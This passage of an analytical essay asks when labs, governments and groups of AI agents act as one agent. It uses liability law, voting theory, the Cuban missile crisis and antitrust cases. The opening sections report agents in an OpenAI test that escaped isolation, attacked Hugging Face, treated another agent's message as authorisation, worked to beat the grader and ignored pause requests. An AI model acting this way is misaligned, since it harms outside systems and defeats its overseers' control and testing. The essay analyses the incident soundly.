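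In 1862, an English court held a London bus company liable after one of its drivers pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it, even though the company had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct rival buses. The court reasoned that the driver was doing the company's work, though in a forbidden way. The company would probably have escaped liability if he had been taking the bus to visit a friend.

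The agents had no authority to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes one agent that reasoned it should not harm outside systems and stopped. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and it treated the message as authorisation. In law, an agent's authority has to come from something the principal has said or done, so another agent can't create it just by saying it exists.

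The rule for employees is harder to apply. Like the bus driver, the agents were still trying to do their job, which was to pass the test OpenAI had set them. But the driver was helping the company's business, whereas an agent that tampers with a test makes it useless to the company that runs it. The driver still seems the closer comparison, because the agents never pursued a purpose unrelated to their assigned work.

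This is only a comparison, because delegates and employees are persons in law, while the same American text treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Brenna Bird, the Iowa Attorney General, took that view when she accused OpenAI of managing a test so badly that "it let its powerful tool infiltrate" other networks. The owner of a tool may have to pay for the harm it does, whether or not anyone authorised the harm, but that liability doesn't make the tool part of the owner. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if the dog wasn't carrying out the owner's plans.

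International law draws a similar line around states. Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. It is responsible for what private people do only in narrower circumstances, chiefly when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this alone did not make the rebels' acts attributable to the United States. By that standard, being in California or selling to the Pentagon doesn't make an AI lab part of the American state.

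### Agents inside agents

So far each boundary has put the AI agents either inside OpenAI or outside it. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit considers systems in which both the whole and its parts can usefully be treated as agents, such as a company and its departments. He wants a mathematical theory that represents a company and an employee as the same kind of object and could describe conflicts between the layers, or a company that gains agency at its employees' expense. He knows of no such theory, and says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a collection of agents.

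A review posted beneath Kulveit's essay offers a small model of the problem, in which a choice counts as having a goal only if, given some set of beliefs and desires, it was better than every alternative. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. One wins if the results match and the other wins if they differ, and each believes the opponent can foresee a fixed choice but not the result of a flip. Flipping is then the best choice for each player. But if both flip, all four combinations of heads and tails are equally likely, and whatever the pair wanted, it could have done at least as well by picking one combination outright. So the pair has no goal by this definition, even though each player does.

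There is some evidence that the agents in July had a goal as a group. METR found that some ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own result. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. OpenAI's report that agents got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause is evidence against a group goal. Despite these conflicts, the agents probably formed a loose group agent for a few days that aimed to beat the grader, a goal OpenAI did not share.

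An agent in that position belongs to two larger systems at once, OpenAI's test and the group. Knowing that it belonged to either one would not have been enough to predict its behaviour, since at least one agent refused to join the attack.

### Whose goals and whose plans

The components of agency can also be split among different people or systems. To act, an agent needs goals, a picture of its situation, a way of making plans and the means to carry them out. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals. Management consultants may supply a plan to a company that already has goals and money. A chief executive may set a lab's goals but depend on others for everything else, including the picture of the situation, and whoever prepares that picture can steer the chief executive. AI workforces could one day supply all of these components except the goals.

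In July OpenAI supplied the computers and the original goal, which was to pass the test. The agents made the plans and formed their own picture of the situation. That picture was wrong about the grader, and this mistake led to most of the damage.

Dividing the event like this helps with a dispute over what it meant. Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with the help of AI, describes two camps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as the rise and fall of a civilisation, with one agent as Philip of Macedon and its successor as Alexander the Great. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that nothing in the record justifies saying that agents felt excitement or frustration. Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer, thought words like "rogue" disguised an ordinary failure, in which OpenAI had run unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a badly isolated system and had not watched them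 closely enough.

Rao concludes that the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal of their own. That seems right. Khlaaf's account explains how the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them, once they could communicate, divided up the work and pursued a shared theory about the grader. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and it can be one even if the agents didn't found a civilisation.

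### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the AI agents' actions were the company's own. OpenAI had described dangerous actions "that no human directed".

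Both descriptions can be true. Bonta's case is that people at OpenAI tested models they knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. He calls the result "entirely foreseeable", blames a culture that puts growth before safety, and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His case doesn't depend on the agents having been part of OpenAI. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, also prevents a developer facing a suit over harm from its AI from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

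The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and commercial arms, and not Sam Altman. Bonta has drawn the boundary around an organisation, which he says was "well aware" of how its models behave. Whether it was aware depends on which employees' knowledge counts as the company's. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and by that rule OpenAI knew in May that agents were escaping their restrictions. For predicting the company's behaviour in July, however, it would have been more useful to know what the people in charge of the tests understood.

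OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that it appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. Bonta says OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account says its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face a day later. By then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

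Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why a court and a forecaster may need different boundaries. A court has to tie each action of an AI to a human principal who can answer for it. But anyone who wants to deter AI systems directly has to sort them into units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on something that will respond to it. OpenAI's agents had no money or reputation to lose. A penalty on OpenAI can change how its staff approach testing, and therefore how the next agents behave, so the company is a sensible target even if the agents were not part of it in July.

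### Boundaries that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose OpenAI's management orders a month's halt to all cybersecurity tests. Someone who defines OpenAI as the management, the staff and the machines they reliably control will expect most testing to stop after some delay and the suppliers to carry on with their business. This is a better forecast than they would make by counting only Sam Altman or by including every supplier. Someone who counts only Altman will expect the tests to stop as soon as he wants them to, and will be wrong if a team decides that its own tests are really quality control or if some agents have found a way to keep running. Someone who includes every supplier will expect Microsoft and Oracle to leave the idle machines switched off, but they are more likely to look for another customer.

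Drawing the boundary too narrowly around a leader causes forecasters to miss what happens lower in the organization. Leaders depend on people who can ignore them and, in some cases, remove them. OpenAI was running persistent agents on unsolved tasks with reduced safeguards, which gave forecasters who knew about it several reasons to expect an attack on Hugging Face. A forecaster who followed only Altman's wishes would have had no reason to expect one, since nobody has suggested that he wanted it. Observers often make the same mistake with states when they treat a president's speeches as a forecast of what the ministries will do.

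When the boundary is too wide, the agent contains parts that work against each other. OpenAI publishes models on Hugging Face, so a boundary around everyone it does business with would contain both the attacker and the victim. Boundaries this wide would also make the Colossus 2 data centre part of two competitors, SpaceXAI and Anthropic. Treating "America" as one agent in a race with China has the same problem, because America contains both OpenAI and the state that is suing it. Predictions about such an agent are also hard to prove wrong, since some part of it will probably have done whatever was predicted.

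One useful test of whether something is part of a larger agent is whether it keeps serving that agent's goals when doing so is against its own interests and no contract requires it. Suppliers mostly do only what their contracts require, while employees often do more. Most of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents never joined the main message board, and in that respect they looked like dependable parts of the company. But the agents that did join had usually been working on impossible tasks, and nobody knows how many of the others would have followed the rules if their tasks had been impossible too.

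## Testing whether a lab or a government acts as one

Drawing a boundary identifies the people and machines that might form a single agent, but they may still have different goals and make conflicting decisions. An organisation acts as one agent if its positions on related questions are consistent and a single set of goals predicts what it does as circumstances change. This depends heavily on how the organisation turns its members' opinions into a decision.

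### A board that contradicts itself

Suppose the three directors on a lab's board have agreed to release a new model if it is safe enough and rivals are about to release their own, and otherwise to hold it back. They vote on each condition and on the release.

| | Is the model safe enough? | Are rivals about to release? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
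| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board has accepted both conditions for a release and then rejected the release. This pattern is called the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed it in courts where several judges vote on both the parts of a case and the verdict, and Pettit extended it to any group that has to give reasons for what it does.

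This board can't give such reasons. If a customer asks why it held the model back, the directors can't blame safety, because most of them think the model is safe enough, and they can't say there was no hurry, because most of them think rivals are about to release. A regulator who read only the votes on the two conditions would have predicted a release.

If each director were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views, independently of the other directors, a board of three would contradict itself in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. In very large groups, the share would approach a quarter. Real directors read the same reports and talk before they vote, so these figures are only illustrations.

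### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. They considered every procedure that turns members' yes-or-no judgements on connected questions into group judgements, and set four conditions. "Universal domain" requires the procedure to work for any consistent opinions the members might hold. "Collective rationality" requires the group to answer every question and never contradict itself. "Anonymity" requires that the result not depend on who holds which opinion. "Systematicity" requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

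No procedure meets all four conditions if a group of two or more has to judge two claims and their combination. The board's votes prove this for three members. Exactly two directors accept each of these statements: the model is safe enough, rivals are about to release, and the board should not release. Anonymity means it makes no difference which two accept a statement, and systematicity means the procedure must treat the three statements alike, so the board has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all contradicts its policy, and so does rejecting them all, because that commits the board to releasing an unsafe model when no rival is about to release. The argument holds however many votes a statement needs to pass.

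### Ways out of the dilemma

A group can still be consistent if it gives up one of the conditions. The board could drop systematicity by voting only on the two premises and applying its policy to the results. It would then release the model, although two of the three directors oppose that. If the policy had a third premise and each director rejected a different one, the board would release a model that no director wanted to release. List uses this extreme case to answer individualists.

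Voting on premises also gives directors a reason to misreport what they think. Director B opposes the release because rivals are not close, but can block it by voting that the model is unsafe. The minutes will then record a belief about safety that most of the board doesn't hold, and will mislead an investigator who treats them as the lab's view of its situation. A chair who wants to stop the release can do so more easily by putting only the release to a vote, since the board will then reject it without having any collective reasons.

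Dropping anonymity means giving some people's judgements more weight than others'. A lab might leave the safety judgement to its safety team and the judgement about rivals to its commercial staff. This makes good use of each group's knowledge, but under this policy it also gives each group a veto. At the extreme, one person decides everything, and the lab is as consistent as that person. It then looks like an extended agent of its chief executive rather than a group agent. Formal votes are a poor guide to whether one person decides everything. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

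The board could also leave a question unanswered unless more than two thirds of the directors agreed on the answer. It could then never contradict itself in this way, but with three directors the rule requires unanimity, and these directors don't all agree on any of the questions. The lab's action would then depend on its default. With the same directors, a lab that releases unless the board objects would release, and a lab that waits for the board's approval would not.

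Finally, the directors' opinions may be similar enough that the problem never comes up. If they always agreed about safety, for example, majority voting could not produce the clash. But their agreement may last only until a new director joins.

In practice, most boards discuss conflicting decisions until they resolve the conflict. List and Pettit describe a similar procedure, in which a group votes, checks the result against its earlier decisions, and revises either the new result or an earlier decision if they conflict. Minutes that show a board doing this are better evidence that it is a group agent than a long series of unanimous votes, because a dominant chief executive could have produced the unanimity.

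### Five simulated countries

The theorem covers what happens inside a group. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) asked how well an outsider can predict a group by treating it as one agent. They compare a detailed model of all the members with a simple model that replaces them with a single agent. A researcher changes something in the detailed model, such as the members' preferences, makes the corresponding change in the simple model, and works out what the group and the single agent would each do. If the results agree for every such change, treating the group as one agent correctly predicts its behaviour.

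This test can reveal a goal that none of the parts has. In one common design for AI systems that learn from rewards, an "actor" chooses whatever a "critic" rates highly, and the critic's only goal is to predict rewards accurately. Neither part has the goal of maximising reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple version with a single decision, that together they behave exactly like one agent that does. People who accuse AI labs of maximising power without anyone intending it are making a similar claim, but they have no complete description of a lab's parts from which to prove it.

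Two agents can share a goal without acting as one. For example, two divisions of a lab that care only about the lab's gain might each have to choose between an old software system and a new one. The lab gains 2 if both choose the new system, 1 if both choose the old one and nothing if they differ. If both are using the old system, they may both keep it, because the lab would gain nothing if only one switched. A single agent would choose the new system for both. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that the pair can fail their test, whereas Kenton and colleagues' method would assign both divisions' decisions to one agent. The pair passes Jørgensen and colleagues' test if each division chooses expecting the other to adapt to its choice.

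Jørgensen and colleagues tried the test on something like a state by simulating five countries, with 99 to 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from pollution at home, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total. The citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from one citizen to another.

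The researchers then intervened on the citizens' preferences. They lowered *a*, the appetite for pollution, by different amounts for different people, as a tax or a campaign might. For each intervention, they calculated the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no citizen could do better by changing only their own behavior.

The simple model has five agents instead of 1,000. Each country has a utility of the same form as a citizen's, with national values *A*, *B* and *D*, and its best choice is *q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*. A country therefore pollutes a little more when the world total falls. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences shift the national values, and the researchers tested the result on 500 new interventions. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the intervention. The table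 gives the average errors, added up over the five countries.

| How each country decides | Baseline error | Error with each country as one agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Randomly drawn dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. That total has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility, so each country is an agent by construction, and the small remaining prediction error comes from the estimation. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Ascribing one goal to each country predicts almost as well in this case, even though the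 procedure has no national goal built in.

In the dictator procedure, a lottery picks a citizen from each country and the country follows that person's preferences. Even the baseline does so badly because the forecaster knows how everyone's preferences have changed but not whom the lottery will pick. A country that kept the same dictator would be a perfect agent in this simulation, with the dictator's goals, because the dictator's utility already has the form that the simple model requires. The 9.3% is therefore less relevant to autocracies with a fixed ruler than to governments in which outsiders can't predict which faction will win the next argument.

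Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting is unrealistic and offer the simulation as a proof of concept. Several other assumptions make the simulated countries easier to treat as agents than real countries are. The citizens vote on a single number, and each likes a number less the further it is from their favourite, so the discursive dilemma can't arise. A lab's board or a cabinet has to settle several connected questions at once. The simulated citizens also respond perfectly to one another, their preferences come from the same narrow range in every country, and each country carries out its vote exactly. The forecaster also sees how each citizen's preferences have changed, which no outsider could know about the staff of a ministry.

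The baseline is also weak because it ignores the intervention. A network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, with no national goals in between, might have done as well as the five agents. Comparing the two would better test whether the goals improve the predictions. The same 1,000 simulated people formed predictable agents under two procedures but not under the third, so with a real organisation such as a government, it is worth finding out how it reaches decisions before guessing at its goals.

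### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

Much can also go wrong when governments carry out their decisions. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The political scientist Graham Allison explained these events in three ways in *Essence of Decision* (1971).

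In Allison's rational actor model, each government is a unitary actor, with one set of goals and one choice to make at a time. The model explains the American blockade of Cuba well. An air strike might have started a war and doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, while a blockade showed resolve and left the next move to Khrushchev. The model explains the Soviet side less well. A government that wanted to install missiles in secret should not have built its launch sites in plain view, in a layout that American analysts already knew. The model is also very flexible, because the decision to install the missiles looks rational whether Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, catch up in nuclear weapons or gain a bargaining chip over Berlin.

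Allison's organisational model treats a government as a collection of departments that follow their own routines. Soviet crews built the launch sites in Cuba as they always had at home, where they had no reason to hide them. Routines also affected the American side. About ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing about whose pilots should fly.

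In the third account, the governmental politics model, decisions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike, and the military chiefs wanted a large one. Defence secretary Robert McNamara and the president's brother Robert came to favour a blockade, and they prevailed after days of argument, partly because the Air Force admitted it could not promise to destroy every missile. Someone who knew only what the United States wanted could have explained the blockade afterwards, but would have struggled to predict it on the first day.

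The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison had made the president look too weak. Presidents choose most of the people they bargain with and decide whose advice counts, he argued, and blaming the bureaucracy for a decision excuses the one person voters can remove. Krasner is convincing about the blockade, which Kennedy supervised closely, but much less convincing about the launch sites, since no leader checks how a construction crew lays out its equipment. A government is therefore most likely to act like a single agent when making the few large decisions its leader follows in person, and least likely to when its staff carry them out.

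Assuming that a government acts as one can be dangerous in a crisis. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. Anyone in Washington who assumed the Soviet Union was acting as one would have concluded that Khrushchev had decided to escalate.

All three models apply to labs. The people at the top usually decide when a lab releases its main AI model, so the rational actor model may predict the date quite well. OpenAI's failure to act on the warnings of May 2026 fits the organisational model better, because the people who saw the warning signs were not the ones who decided how to respond.

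### Wendt's case that states are persons

Allison treated the unitary state as a simplification that is useful for some purposes. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004) that states really have intentions. Like List, he took successful predictions based on a state's goals as evidence that the goals are real. He also argued that these goals don't reduce to those of the state's officials, because a policy can stay the same even when all the officials change. He was less sure that states resemble living organisms, and even less sure that they are conscious.

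Colin Wight, another theorist of international relations, replied in the same year that only people act. On Wight's view, a state is a structure that gives officials their roles, powers and resources. Calling the structure a person hides the individuals who gave the orders and those who carried them out.

An official's own goals often explain very little of what the official does. A diplomat may spend a week defending a position he or she privately thinks is foolish, and a successor with different opinions will go on defending it. Wendt's description covers such cases better than Wight's warning does. But individual people do carry out every act of a state, and Wight's warning is a good one for assigning blame.

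The argument from successful prediction supports Wendt only on subjects where the predictions succeed. New governments usually pay the debts of old ones and defend the same borders, so on those subjects it makes sense to treat the state as an agent with lasting goals. But a state has no single goal on a subject where its ministries contradict one another. An investigator can therefore ask on which subjects the United States or China behaves like an agent, rather than whether it is one in general.

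### Deterring a state from building superintelligence

The answer matters for proposals that depend on one government influencing another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another's most ambitious AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain decisive control through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals could disrupt the project with anything from covert cyberattacks on training to physical strikes on data centres. They argue that because sabotage is relatively easy, the leading AI powers are already in this position.

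Their reasoning treats states as agents that, in a world without a central authority, build up their strength because they need security, not because they desire dominance. The distinction matters because a state that wants security should halt a project that is likely to provoke an attack, while one that wants dominance might accept the risk.

Deterrence also depends on how the state works internally. The government has to notice the threat, believe it, care about what it would lose, and be able to stop the work. Suppose a president is fully deterred and orders a halt, but the order has to pass through a ministry, a lab and the company that runs the data centre. If each has an independent 90% chance of carrying it out, the chance that training stops is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Otherwise, the rival sees the project continue and may take that for defiance, as Americans might have done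 when the spy plane was shot down over Cuba. Labs do not always do what their governments ask, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

Sabotage, unlike deterrence, doesn't require the target to be an agent. Cutting the power to a data centre stops it from training models whether or not anyone in government has changed their mind. The threat of sabotage could also work on a lab directly, because a company that stands to lose billions of dollars' worth of chips has its own reasons to stop. But a government that badly wanted the project to go ahead might offer to cover the losses.

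To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other clearly which steps would lead to which responses, place data centres far from cities, and make it possible to see what is happening inside them. The last measure helps most if states are not unitary, because a rival that can inspect a data centre doesn't have to rely on a president's word that training has stopped. But inspection can't help a president who has no way of stopping the training. They also list agreeing on thresholds for escalation among the problems that have no purely technical solution. Such agreements are harder to keep when departments have their own routines and interests.

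### When American courts count several firms as one

American judges have developed a test for when several organisations act as one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two parties, so a court must first decide whether the accused are separate or a single entity.

In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because their interests are the same. The Court compared them to a team of horses under one driver. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the league's teams had licensed their logos through a company they owned jointly, which gave Reebok the exclusive right to use them on hats. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence,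 sued, and the league replied that it was a single entity when it licensed logos. All nine justices disagreed, because the teams had separate owners and competed for fans, players and sales. The teams remained "independent centers of decisionmaking" even when they acted through one company. The Court decided only that the licence counted as joint action by separate parties, not whether it was illegal.

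Under this doctrine, Google and Google DeepMind are one entity, while OpenAI and Anthropic are separate entities. But the doctrine is a poor test of agency in List and Pettit's sense. Courts would treat the company whose board cast contradictory votes as one entity, however inconsistent its beliefs were. Judges look at ownership, control and competing interests because they aim to protect competition between firms that would otherwise make their own decisions.

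### The suit over a slowdown

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the separate firms had acted jointly. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the suit places most of the coordination on September 12. That day, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. Within hours, Sam Altman, Elon Musk (SpaceXAI's chief executive) and Demis Hassabis (the chair of Google DeepMind) said publicly that they agreed. The subscribers argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying users across the country.

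*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built from the companies' own public statements, which are unusual evidence in a conspiracy case. Law360's headline, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, quotes the subscribers' phrase for the alleged deal. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

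The subscribers cannot win just by showing that four leaders share an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to bring such a case to trial, since competitors often react in the same way to the same events. Each lab might favour a slowdown for its own reasons, just as pedestrians each open an umbrella when it starts to rain. Courts therefore look for further signs of an agreement, such as conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. Delaying its best model while competitors were free to overtake it would be conduct of this kind for a lab, but merely praising a slowdown would not. Conduct against self-interest was also the test of whether a supplier belongs to a larger agent.

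Labs have good reasons to want some cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that competition pushes labs to cut corners on safety, and that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Fear of antitrust law may deter labs from cooperating even when it would clearly be beneficial.

Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption. The most common view was that existing law is enough to distinguish real safety work from a disguised cartel, but that the agencies should give companies guidance, for instance by telling them in advance whether a particular plan is acceptable. One expert said industries have long used safety as a cover for rules against competition. Another doubted that a court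 may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The Court rejected the society's argument that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings.

Federal officials responded more harshly. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time are sincere. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. President Trump had also rejected the labs' calls for regulation. On this subject the federal government looks much like a unitary actor, although it would look the same if its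 officials were following the president's lead.

As long as that position holds, antitrust law gives the labs a strong reason to keep making decisions separately. Anyone who treats "the AI industry" as one agent has to explain how its members coordinate when an open agreement could lead to legal action against them. A government-ordered slowdown would not raise this problem, and the subscribers say they do not object to companies asking for one.

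The suit also depends on whether a leader's words commit the company. Altman wrote that "we" need not wait for an exemption, which sounds like a statement on OpenAI's behalf. Hassabis chairs one part of Google, and his support for a slowdown doesn't show that Google's management had accepted one. If a chief executive can slow a lab's research with a social media message, four such messages come close to an agreement among four companies, but they may have been only four people's opinions if the decision belongs to a board or to the people who allocate computing capacity.

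## Finding out who decides inside the organisation

A chief executive's message can slow a lab's research only if the chief executive has the authority to slow it or the people with that authority go along. To find out which, an investigator can start with the company's charter and list of shareholders, work out who may appoint and dismiss whom, and calculate each person's voting power. People without a vote can also block a decision, so the next step is to list everyone whose refusal would stop it. The investigator can then ask whether someone else in the leader's place would have chosen differently.

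### Control rights at the five labs

| Lab | Who chooses the board | Who could dismiss the person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The board |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the co-founders' special share decides the other three | The board |
| Google DeepMind | It belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders together have just over half of the votes | Alphabet's management |
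| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls more than half of Meta's votes | Meta's board, but Zuckerberg can replace the board |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, through his shares in SpaceX | Only Musk, in effect |

Musk's control is the most secure. He had 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX before it sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document filed for that sale, he elects most of the board as long as he holds a majority of the Class B votes. Only Class B holders can remove him from his posts. Shareholders complained in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that Musk therefore can't be removed unless he votes for it.

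Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares, but they carry extra votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin each have roughly a quarter of the votes.

Anthropic divides control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before going public in November, the trust elects a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The co-founders jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that this share lapses after the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but *Anthropic After the IPO*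 (Zinner, 2026) notes that their shares carry no vote on general matters.

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors of the OpenAI company, and it can also remove them. Microsoft held about 27% of the company in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, but that stake gave it no right to appoint directors. In practice the Foundation and the company are hard to tell apart. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, found in September that every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, also sat on the company's board. To dismiss the company's directors, most of the Foundation's directors would therefore have to remove themselves from that board.

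OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware required a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has joined its board. But the agreement may not last. In June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change any terms that stood in the way of a good share price.

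### How much a vote is worth

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf pointed out that a person's share of the votes can be a poor measure of their influence on the result. The index named after him counts, for each voter, the winning groups that would lose without that voter.

Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the votes, and a majority decides. Four groups can win: A with B, A with C, B with C, and all three together. In each pair both members are decisive, because the pair loses its majority if either leaves. When all three agree, nobody is decisive, because any two would still win. Each shareholder is therefore decisive twice, out of six times in total, so all three have an index of one third, even though A holds more votes.

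If A, B and C hold 51%, 25% and 24% of the shares, A wins alone or with any combination of the others, and is decisive every time. B and C are never decisive, so A has an index of 1 and they each have 0, although together they own almost half of the company.

Banzhaf's example was a county board in New York State whose members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. A proposal needed 16 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it, and the other three could never change a result.

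Anthropic's general vote works like the case of 51%. The founders' share always wins, so the public's 49.9% has an index of 0. But no single founder controls that share. If each of the seven has one vote on how to use it, a founder is decisive only when the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways they could vote, or about 31%. So Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share follows the public's votes, so a few abstentions could let ordinary shareholders decide.

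Alphabet is closer to the first example. Page and Brin win if they agree. If they disagree, either founder needs only about half of the other shareholders' votes to win.

Small changes in a board can also matter a great deal. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's board in early October 2026, before the company went public, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie. If the two sides had voted as blocs, the shareholders' directors would have won every time, even though the charter gave the trust a majority of the seats. Nothing suggests that they voted that way. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of a real board.

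### Whose refusal would stop a decision

A list of people who could stop a decision has to be drawn up for one specific decision, because the people who could stop a model's release differ from those who could stop a chief executive's dismissal. The list should include only people who are hard to replace in time. An engineer who refuses to start a training run doesn't belong on it if a colleague can start the run an hour later.

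OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation and chaired by Kolter, has the right to halt a release. It seems to have used its authority. Kolter testified in a trial between Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times", that its questions had delayed other models too, and that there had been no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee matters, but it might also have met no pushback because it asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

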